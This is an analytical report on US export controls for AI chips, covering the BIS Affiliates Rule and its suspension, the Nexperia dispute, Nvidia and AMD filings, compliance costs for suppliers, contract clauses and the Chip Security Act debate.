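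### When owners have different terms, or nobody knows their share

BIS restricts some listed parties more than others. A seller might need a licence to supply company A with anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption that BIS will refuse. To supply company B, it might need a licence only for items on BIS's control list, and BIS would decide each application on its merits. If A and B together own half of a customer, the "rule of most restrictiveness" gives the customer A's terms, even if A owns only 20 percent and B owns 30.

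The same principle applies to licence exceptions. A supplier can use an exception for a jointly owned customer only if it is available for all of the customer's listed owners. The principle also affects which foreign-made products need a licence. In one of BIS's examples, an owner whose listing carries a footnote for foreign-made goods holds only 15 percent of a company, but the footnote applies to the whole company because other listed parties bring the total to 50 percent.

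A supplier will often know that a listed party owns part of a customer but not how much. Under Red Flag 29, which BIS added for this situation, the supplier has an "affirmative duty" to find out the percentage. If it can't, it must apply for a licence unless an exception is available. The application has to name the listed owners and explain what the supplier did to establish their share. If BIS finds that the share is below half, it returns the application with a note that no licence is required. Otherwise the application is likely to fail. In its press release on the rule, BIS reminded exporters that they can always apply for a licence, but that it generally reviews applications under a presumption of denial (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

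Red Flag 29 doesn't apply to a supplier that knows of no listed owner, because the red flag depends on knowledge. But the licence requirement applies regardless of what the supplier knows, so if the customer turns out to be half owned by a listed party, the supplier has unknowingly broken the rules. BIS would consider the supplier's ignorance only when setting the penalty. This is hard to square with BIS's general guidance that exporters usually have no duty to "go behind" what a customer tells them when there are no red flags.

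BIS eased the rule's introduction with a temporary general licence, which suppliers could use without applying. It allowed shipments to newly restricted affiliates in two groups of friendly countries, including the Netherlands, Germany and Japan. It also allowed shipments to joint ventures almost anywhere, if one partner had its headquarters in the United States or one of those countries and was not itself restricted. A joint venture between an American chip designer and a listed Chinese company could have received shipments under the licence, unless BIS had listed the venture by name, as it did with AMD's joint venture.

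### The Treasury's older rule

BIS copied the 50 percent test from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which has long applied it to companies owned by people under American sanctions. BIS expected this to make compliance easier, because exporters should already have been checking ownership for sanctions.

The Affiliates Rule's ownership test is nearly the same as the Treasury's, but the consequences differ. If the Treasury's sanctions block a company, Americans must freeze any of its property they hold and are barred from almost all dealings with it, including accepting its money. The Affiliates Rule, like the Entity List itself, restricts goods, software and technology subject to the EAR, but not money. But it applies to anyone who moves such items, including a Taiwanese server maker with no American staff.

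The BIS rule is also more demanding than the Treasury's in some respects. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*, it is broader because it considers the licence requirements of all the relevant shareholders and applies the strictest. Winston & Strawn's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Starting Nov 10* adds that the Treasury's rule does not require a company to establish the exact shareholding once it knows that a restricted party owns any shares.

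The Treasury's rule has stayed in force while BIS's rule has been suspended (National Law Review, *BIS’s 50% Rule*, 2026). A supplier that stopped all ownership checks in November 2025 could therefore do business with a blocked company by mistake.

### In force for six weeks, then suspended twice

The rule was in force for 42 days. On October 30, 2025, the United States and China reached a trade truce in Busan, South Korea. Under the deal, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule and Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* reports that China also agreed to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. Several of these materials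 go into chips.

Exporters first heard about the suspension in a television interview with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Bureau of Industry and Security made it official with *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which took effect on November 10, 2025. The suspension covers restricted owners from every country, including Russia and Iran, even though it was part of a deal with China.

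On September 23, 2026, Bessent announced that the truce would continue for two more months, but he did not explicitly include the Affiliates Rule. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) complained in October that companies had to assume the rule would stay suspended. BIS filed its notice on November 5, four days before the first suspension ran out.

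On November 9, China's commerce ministry announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 American organisations it had listed in April 2025. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that exporters must still apply to the ministry before sending those organisations dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

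As of early December, the American suspension was still due to end on January 10, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) is inconsistent about whether the suspension includes that day. Its summary uses "through" January 10, while its formal dates section uses "until." January 10 is a Sunday, so this will affect few shipments, but a supplier shipping that day should assume that the rule is back in effect.

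If BIS does nothing, the rule will return as it was, but without the two provisions that eased its introduction. The temporary general licence expired in late 2025, and the savings clause protected only goods already on their way on September 29, 2025. Unless BIS issues new versions of both, a supplier to a Dutch company with a listed owner will need a licence immediately, unlike in 2025.

BIS received 29 public comments on the rule but did not consider them before either suspension, leaving them for future rulemaking. It has not announced whether it plans to change anything before January.

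### Whether Red Flag 29 applies during the suspension

Lawyers disagree about whether suppliers must still find out a listed owner's exact share while the rule is suspended. Crowell & Moring advises in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that the duty under Red Flag 29 continues. Baker McKenzie reads the suspension as covering every amendment the rule made.

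The doubt goes back to a drafting mistake. Rules in the Federal Register make changes through numbered instructions, and the 2025 suspension notice listed which instructions would come back into effect a year later, with numbers up to 29. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) pointed out that the Affiliates Rule had only 17 instructions. The list also left out instruction 2, which added Red Flag 29, so on a literal reading BIS might not have suspended that red flag. The firm wondered whether the numbers were typing errors.

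Baker McKenzie is right that the stay covers Red Flag 29. The operative part of the 2025 notice stays the rule's amendments to five parts of the EAR, including part 732. The only substantive change the Affiliates Rule made to part 732 was to add Red Flag 29, so a stay of the amendments to that part has to include it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads its notice the same way. Its *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* still contains the text of Red Flag 29, with a note that the paragraph was stayed until November 9, 2026. The November 2026 notice then extended the stay of the same five sets of amendments to January 10.

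The stray numbers are probably left over from an earlier draft that would have removed the new text and later restored it, one instruction at a time. Other errors make this more believable. The original rule gave two expiry dates for its temporary licence, November 28 and December 1, and the 2026 notice misstates the date BIS published the rule.

Crowell & Moring is right that record-keeping duties continue during the suspension, and other red flags still apply to companies with listed owners. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year Effective November 10* explains that BIS has returned to the legally distinct standard, under which it has told exporters to make sure an unlisted subsidiary won't pass goods to its restricted parent. Two red flags apply regardless of who owns the customer. Red Flag 24 covers new customers whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with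 those of a listed company, and Red Flag 25 covers new customers who order something the supplier designed for a customer BIS has since listed.

The rule changes what a supplier must establish before shipping. Suppose a supplier knows that a listed company owns somewhere between 40 and 60 percent of a customer. During the suspension, the supplier can ship if it has good grounds to believe the customer will keep the goods. With the rule in force, those grounds wouldn't help, and the supplier would have to find out whether the stake was above or below half.

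### Nexperia, a company that its owner cannot control

The best-known company to come under the rule is Nexperia, a Dutch firm that makes transistors and other simple components rather than AI chips. Carmakers and electronics companies use these components in huge numbers. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024 but did not list Nexperia, which could keep buying American equipment and software because it was a legally distinct company. On September 29, 2025, the Affiliates Rule extended Wingtech's restrictions to Nexperia.

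That same month, the Dutch government intervened in Nexperia, citing "serious governance shortcomings" and a threat to important technological knowledge in Europe, according to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*. Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's founder and Nexperia's chief executive at the time, allegedly had a conflict of interest and had tried to dismiss three non-Chinese board members. A Dutch court suspended Zhang and took control of Nexperia away from Wingtech.

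China retaliated by temporarily banning exports of Nexperia chips packaged in the southern city of Dongguan, which led to shortages at carmakers, according to The Standard's *Nexperia sues Wingtech and its founder, demanding compensation for damages*. The ban was so effective because Nexperia depended on its Dongguan plant. It made much of its silicon in Europe but sent it to China for packaging, and about 70 percent of its shipments came from Dongguan, the head of its Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

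The shortages eased after both governments backed down. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the court's measures remained, and the company has split in two. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, directly to the Chinese plants, and the Chinese business found local suppliers instead. Its chief executive, John Chang, says it can design, make and package its products entirely within China, and that delivery times for some components have fallen from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks (ABC Color, *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos*, 2026). The Chinese business is still moving its existing product lines to the new suppliers.

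The evidence that the Affiliates Rule caused the car industry's shortages is weak, though people sometimes blame it for them. The rule restricts what suppliers can send to Nexperia, not what Nexperia can sell, so it didn't stop carmakers from buying transistors. China's export ban did, and China imposed it in response to the Dutch government's decision on Nexperia. The temporary licence also covered shipments to Nexperia in the Netherlands throughout the six weeks the rule was in force. The American rule may have influenced the Dutch decision, since both came in the same month, but the Dutch government's stated reasons concerned how Wingtech was running the company.

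Nexperia shows what can happen when a rule is based on ownership rather than control. Its interim chief executive told Reuters in November 2026 that Wingtech still owns the shares but can't exercise control, as Lianhe Zaobao's *安世半导体CEO：仍有可能与中国业务重新整合* (2026) reports. On January 10, the rule would still treat Nexperia's Dutch headquarters as if it were Wingtech. Suppliers would need a licence even though a European court has removed the listed owner from the management, which should greatly reduce the risk that American equipment in Nexperia's European factories reaches Wingtech.

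BIS lets a restricted affiliate ask the committee that runs the Entity List to exclude it from its owner's listing. The committee can grant the request if it finds no significant risk of diversion, but the decision must be unanimous. A company in Nexperia's position has a strong case, though it might have to do without some American supplies while it waits for a decision.

A sale of shares would also take Nexperia's European business outside the rule. The managers whom the Dutch court appointed proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese operations while outside investors took a majority of the rest. Wingtech's stake in the European business would then fall below 50 percent, while the Chinese business would remain under the rule. Wingtech rejected the plan as "an expropriation", according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*. Nexperia is suing Wingtech,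 Zhang and two of its own Chinese units for $2 billion, and Wingtech is seeking $8 billion from the Dutch government. The ownership dispute is unlikely to be settled before January.

### Listed companies, their subsidiaries and the limits of the test

The main argument for the rule is that restricted parties can set up new companies much faster than BIS can list them. BIS told exporters that listed parties had been creating foreign companies to get around their restrictions, and that it had to keep publishing rules to add those companies by name. The Affiliates Rule would have covered Inspur's subsidiaries on the first day if the listed parent owned at least half of each.

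A listed company can still get around the rule, but doing so is more trouble than registering a wholly owned subsidiary. It can reduce its stake to 49 percent, which leaves others owning most of the business, or hide its stake behind a nominee, who might keep the company or talk to investigators. BIS has asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower than 50 percent. A lower threshold would make evasion harder, but it would also restrict many more companies in which a listed party is only an investor.

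No ownership test will catch a company like Maginfra, which has no link to a listed party on paper. For such customers, the older red flags about shared managers and inherited orders are more useful than the percentage test, and they apply whether or not the rule is suspended.

The most serious problem is that suppliers can't simply look up whether a customer is restricted because of its owners. The US government publishes a Consolidated Screening List of restricted parties, but BIS acknowledges that the list will no longer be complete once the rule is in force, because it won't include affiliates that BIS hasn't named. Commercial databases fill part of the gap, but they depend on company registers, which in some countries are incomplete or closed to the public. A supplier could check every customer against a good database and still break the rule because a shareholder lied about ownership.

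BIS estimated that the rule would lead to only 245 more licence applications a year. That looks low for a rule that extends every listing to foreign subsidiaries, unless BIS expects most suppliers to drop affected customers instead of applying. The number of applications would also be low if many suppliers never discovered that they needed a licence.

BIS could reduce this burden without weakening the rule much. It has said it may publish guidance on particular companies that fall under the rule, as the Treasury does for sanctions. Even an incomplete list would prevent many accidental violations, because BIS can use intelligence and licence records that no exporter can see. BIS could also promise not to penalise a supplier that documented an ownership check and had no reason to doubt the result. The licence requirement would still apply as soon as anyone discovered the listed owner, and suppliers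 would have a reason to keep records.

BIS introduced the rule because it had concluded that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security, and the government then suspended the rule under the trade truce in return for minerals. That may have been a good trade, since American manufacturers need rare earths and China might not have released them for anything less. But the rule's return now depends on negotiations that have little to do with whether listed companies are buying through subsidiaries, and the National Law Review expects the rule to remain a bargaining tool.

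This is particularly hard on suppliers with long contracts. ArentFox Schiff warned in 2025 against agreeing to supply a listed company's subsidiary if the contract would outlast the suspension, because the supplier might then need a licence to fulfil it. With a suspension of only two months, the warning applies to almost any order for servers that the supplier hasn't already built.

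## What these obligations cost suppliers

Suppliers can hardly budget for the Affiliates Rule when they don't know whether it will return in January. Company filings, BIS notices and penalty announcements give figures for many of the other costs. The largest figures come from restrictions on new sales. Figures for the cost of tracking past sales are much harder to find.

### What Nvidia and AMD tell investors

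American securities law requires public companies to describe the main risks to their business. Lawyers write these passages partly to protect the company from shareholder suits, so they mention almost anything that could go wrong. Readers can often learn more from a change in the wording than from what a passage says in any one filing.

Nvidia warned in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to January 25, that reports of diversion could hurt its business even if they were untrue. In its quarterly report for the period to July 26, Nvidia (2026) added to the same paragraph that "we do not have physical control of our products after sale", that it must rely on the compliance programmes of customers and partners, and that a compliance failure at one of those companies could hurt its business. This fits what happened at Megaspeed, which received chips through an assembly partner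 months after Nvidia had blocked it.

The July report also covers customers whose status changes. Nvidia expects the Entity List "to change from time to time" and says it could face penalties for violations it didn't know about. It also says that export controls have already restricted how downstream users may use, resell, repair or transfer its products, and that being unable to honour warranties or service contracts would weaken its competitive position. Nvidia does not estimate the cost in these warnings.

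Nvidia also treats compulsory chip tracking as a risk. It groups tracking with mechanisms that could disable a chip, and warns that such mandates could create security weaknesses and reduce demand. This warning is somewhat at odds with Nvidia's own requirement that its foreign neocloud customers use tracking software, although software that only reports is easier to defend than a feature that can switch a chip off.

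According to the July report, Nvidia has agreed with some AI cloud companies to buy any committed computing capacity they fail to sell. The passage doesn't mention export controls, but if one of these companies had to drop a large Chinese customer because of the remote access rule, Nvidia could end up paying for the idle chips.

AMD describes a similar inventory problem in its report for the second quarter of 2026. It commits to buying components long before it knows what customers will want, and sometimes pays for them in advance, so a cancelled order can leave it with parts it can't use. AMD says this risk has increased as its commitments have grown. A customer's listing has much the same effect as a cancelled order, even if the customer still wants the chips.

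Nvidia's next quarterly report is late. On December 4, 2026, the company told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it was re-evaluating whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and how this might affect its accounts, according to CBS News' *Nvidia delays SEC quarterly report as it investigates "material weaknesses"*. Taiwanese companies build many of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips, so the review may concern indirect sales like those that reached Megaspeed.

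Nvidia also disclosed material weaknesses, which are gaps in a company's controls that could let a serious accounting error go unnoticed. It blamed senior managers for setting the wrong tone and not reporting their relationships. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that the board's investigation began with Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive and now also covers possible breaches of export rules. The weaknesses themselves concern management conduct, so they are not a cost of tracking chips.

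Nvidia's shares still fell 8 percent that day after a report that the filing would probably be late, according to The Standard's *Nvidia delays quarterly filing as board probes CEO Huang, export-control practices*. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares. At roughly $202 each, the price it paid to buy back stock in July, an 8 percent fall amounts to almost $400 billion in market value, far more than any past export penalty. It is unclear how much of the fall reflects export controls.

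### The cost of checking, and BIS's estimates

Suppliers used to compare a customer's name with a list. To prepare for the return of the Affiliates Rule, National Law Review (2026) advises companies to find out whether their screening software can also identify a customer's owners. It also recommends reviewing distributors and joint-venture partners, asking customers for more information about who controls them, and repeating these checks periodically. The repetition makes this expensive. A computer can check a name in seconds every night, but a person has to read a chain of company registrations, perhaps in several languages, and decide what to do if part of the chain is missing.

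BIS must estimate how much paperwork each of its rules will create. In Federal Register notices, it has estimated about half an hour for a licence application, three minutes for an electronic export filing and less than a minute for keeping a record. BIS expected the Affiliates Rule to lead to 245 extra applications a year. At half an hour each, these would take about 120 hours a year across all applicants worldwide.

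These estimates cover the time it takes to fill in and file the forms, but very little of the work before that. A single distributor that spent half an hour a year checking the owners of each of 1,000 customers would use 500 hours, four times BIS's figure for everyone. Most of those customers would have no listed owner, so they would never appear in an estimate based on applications. The figures also omit lawyers' fees, the cost of holding goods while BIS decides, and sales that a supplier gives up because applying isn't worth the trouble.

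The half-hour estimate is particularly unrealistic for an application under Red Flag 29, which must explain everything the supplier did to find out a listed owner's share. The monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned data centers in Malaysia and the other four countries are more routine, and a company with good sales records could largely automate them.

Pings are cheap and visits cost more, but following up on the results could cost more than either, especially if a lawyer has to decide whether the supplier can keep servicing the customer.

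### Delays and unsold stock

The EAR give the government 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the president, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions. Nvidia brings out a new generation of chips every year, so a 90-day wait takes up about a quarter of a server's time as the latest model. The customer may buy something else in the meantime, and Nvidia warns that opportunities can "evaporate" before the government decides.

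The wait also causes problems because chips take a long time to make. Nvidia's manufacturing lead times have sometimes exceeded twelve months, and it can't cancel some of its component orders. It therefore has to commit money to a product before it can know who will own the customer, or what the rules will be, on the day of delivery. A chip designer can usually redirect a standard processor to another buyer, but a server maker has more trouble with racks configured for one customer's building, and hardware designed for a single restricted market may have no other buyers.

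Even a licence doesn't guarantee a sale. In February 2026 the US government began to license small shipments of Nvidia's H200 chips to particular Chinese customers, but China restricted the purchases. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for inventory and purchase commitments it no longer needed. The few chips it shipped had to enter the United States for inspection, which made them subject to a 25 percent tariff, and Nvidia couldn't pass any of the tariff on to the buyers.

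Lost customers are the hardest cost to measure, because a foreign buyer who chooses another supplier doesn't have to give a reason. Nvidia says export controls encourage customers to design American chips out of their systems, though it has an interest in saying so. Its data center revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026, so any such losses have so far been small compared with the growth in demand. They could matter more once chips are easier to get.

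### Money that suppliers have lost or paid

The best-known loss is Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge on the H20, its chip for the Chinese market. The charge covered excess stock and commitments to buy more parts. On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of the chips that quarter, and those sales remained lawful, but it couldn't ship another $2.5 billion (Nvidia, 2025). The government granted licences that August, but sales under them brought in only about $60 million.

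AMD took an $800 million charge over its MI308 chip for the same reason. The charge reduced its adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, from about 54 percent to 43 percent for the second quarter of 2025, according to AMD (2025). Taipei Times (2025) reports that AMD had expected the restrictions to cost it $1.5 billion in revenue that year. Adding the two figures would count some losses twice, because the chips AMD wrote off were some of the ones it had expected to sell.

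| Company and sum | Rule behind it | Connection with duties after a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, $4.5 billion charge | Licence requirement for the H20, 2025 | None, but shows how much stock a sudden restriction can strand |
| AMD, $800 million charge | Licence requirement for the MI308, 2025 | None, for the same reason |
| Nvidia, $0.4 billion charge | H200 licences that China made hard to use | None |
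| Cadence, more than $140 million in penalties | Entity List | Close: it kept supplying a university after BIS listed it |
| TSMC, a possible $1 billion or more | Controls on chips for Huawei | Partial: chips made for one customer turned up with another |

Cadence, an American company that makes chip design software, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to supplying China's National University of Defense Technology. BIS had listed the university in February 2015, but Cadence kept selling to it under its alias, Central South CAD Center. According to the Justice Department, some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary concealed the real customer from the company's compliance staff. The alias wasn't on the list at first, so even frequent name checks would have missed the sales unless someone also asked why the customer was at the university's address.

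Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, could face a penalty of $1 billion or more because a chip it had made for Sophgo, a Chinese designer, matched one inside a Huawei AI processor. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. The civil penalty can't exceed twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion penalty would imply at least $500 million of sales. Any violation would have occurred when TSMC made and shipped the chips, but the chips ended up with someone other than the customer, which is also the problem suppliers face after a sale.

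The cap can go much higher. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of AI servers to China, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports*. A cap of twice that value would be about $5 billion, which few server makers or distributors could pay.

### How contracts shift the risk

A supplier can't sign away its liability to BIS, but it can use the contract to decide who pays when something goes wrong. The most basic term is an ownership warranty, the customer's promise that listed parties don't own it. A promise that they own less than half isn't enough, because Red Flag 29 applies as soon as the supplier knows of any listed owner whose share is uncertain. A better warranty would name every listed owner and its percentage. If the warranty proves false, the supplier has still broken the rules but can claim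 damages, though that claim may be worth little against a customer that lied about its ownership.

The warranty describes the customer only on the day it signs, so the contract should also require the customer to report any change of control. Suppliers want to know about an acquisition before it closes, but acquirers often want to keep it secret until then. A workable compromise is for the customer to notify the supplier on the day the deal is publicly announced, and for the supplier to pause deliveries until it has checked the new owner. Notice clauses can't help with a new restricted-party listing, because the customer gets no warning either.

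Audit rights have to cover warehouses and unopened boxes, as Nvidia's experience at Megaspeed shows, and the customer must get permission from the landlord of any building that houses the machines. The supplier will then have to act on whatever its auditors see.

Suppliers also need the right to suspend deliveries and support. Many contracts excuse a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing, but a customer could argue that a supplier that signed in late 2026 knew the Affiliates Rule might return in January. It is safer to name that event in the contract and specify what happens to prepaid support. A supplier with business in China needs local advice, since Chinese law can penalise companies for carrying out foreign restrictions against Chinese parties.

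Resale limits require the customer to get the supplier's consent before selling the servers and to make the next buyer accept the same terms. These limits weaken with each sale. The supplier usually has no contract with the third owner and may not know that it exists, so after a breach the supplier has a claim against the first customer but no way to get the server back.

A buy-back clause deals with this by letting the supplier recover the machines itself. The Entity List generally doesn't stop anyone from buying from a listed party, so a supplier could buy them back even after a listing, unless General Prohibition Ten applied to the servers. It might still need a licence to move covered chips from Malaysia to a new customer in Singapore. The main difficulty is the price, because a customer that has just lost its supply of spare parts may be eager to sell, but one that can't buy more chips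 has good reason to keep the ones it has.

### A customer listed halfway through an order

The numbers in this example are invented. A server maker agrees to sell 400 servers at $300,000 each, in four batches of 100. Each server costs $270,000 to build, so the maker expects a profit of $3 million on each batch and $12 million in all. The customer pays a 20 percent deposit on the whole order, or $24 million, and the rest as each batch arrives.

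BIS lists the customer after the second delivery. The third batch is finished but still in a warehouse, so the savings clause doesn't cover it. The server maker has already bought $20 million of parts for the fourth. It doesn't expect to get a licence, so it sells the finished batch and the parts to other buyers at a discount.

| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| Profit on the two delivered batches | +6 |
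| Third batch, which cost 27 and sells for 24 | −3 |
| Parts for the fourth batch, which cost 20 and sell for 17 | −3 |
| Storage, interest and lawyers | −1 |
| Result | −1 |

The server maker expected a $12 million profit on the order and has instead lost $1 million, although it has broken no rule and the customer has paid every bill. If the third batch had been on a plane when BIS acted, the server maker could have delivered it and made $3 million on it instead of losing $3 million, which would have brought the order's total profit to $5 million.

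The deposit matters even more. Half of it, $12 million, was for the two batches that never arrived, and the table assumes that the server maker returns this money. If the contract lets the server maker keep it, the server maker makes $11 million, nearly as much as it first expected. The customer would probably resist such a clause, and a court might refuse to enforce it because the sum is well above the actual loss of $7 million. Both sides might more easily accept a clause that lets the server maker deduct its documented losses and return the rest. The customer will also want a refund if it has prepaid for three years of repairs to the 200 delivered servers and those repairs now need a licence.

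### Small distributors and large designers

A loss of this kind matters little to a large designer. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026, so its entire H20 charge equals about three and a half days of sales at that rate. A small distributor might have most of its capital in one order, so such a loss could bankrupt it.

The checking costs are also mostly fixed. An ownership database and a compliance officer cost about the same whether a company sells ten racks a year or a thousand. Large designers can leave much of the checking to others. In the year to January 2026, two direct customers accounted for 36 percent of Nvidia's sales by value, and Nvidia can investigate those two thoroughly. Many other companies buy its chips through server makers and distributors, and Nvidia can leave most of the screening of those buyers to the intermediaries.

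This division makes sense because the distributor knows the buyer and is most likely to notice a strange delivery address. But the distributor lacks the designer's serial number records and power to demand answers. A customer that dislikes being questioned can switch distributors more easily than it can find an alternative to Nvidia. Designers could cheaply reduce the imbalance by sharing the results of their own checks with distributors.

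Large designers, unlike small companies, attract congressional hearings, and a single diverted rack can become international news. They may also have to answer for thousands of sales they didn't make, but they can afford lawyers. If small distributors can't, some will leave the business, which would make the market easier to monitor but give data centers less choice. Others may check less and hope nothing goes wrong, which would be the worst outcome for BIS.

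### The claim that verification would raise sales

In June 2026, six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders to support the Chip Security Act. They argued that verification would lead to "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, NBC News reported. Chip industry lobbyists say the requirements would hold the industry back.

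The six companies would probably gain from a law that made chip suppliers buy tracking services. Some of the lobbying for such a law is open. *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by the location-verification company GeoComply and a partner organisation, ASF, urged Congress in February to pass the bill and promoted "existing location verification technology". The bill's sponsors, who have nothing to sell, make a similar argument. In a March letter published by Senator Cotton's office (2026), they told the commerce secretary that new methods against diversion would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind" and open new markets.

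Opponents argue instead that a government mandate would make foreign buyers doubt the security and privacy of American technology. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* makes this argument, though it accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify locations. Nvidia gives investors a similar warning. Chip makers have a financial interest in the matter because they would pay for the checks.

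The letter's most believable claim is that approvals would be faster. Since November 19, most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore have needed a licence for covered chips, and BIS has more reason to approve an applicant that can show where its earlier chips are. But the bill doesn't require BIS to approve anything faster, and suppliers could satisfy its June text with audits, without buying a tracking service. The claim about sales is weaker, because Nvidia's data center revenue grew 110 percent in a year without any such law. It is hard to see what verification would have added, except perhaps in countries where BIS would otherwise refuse licences. Commerce could test both claims by publishing how long it takes to decide applications with and without location checks, and how many of each it approves.
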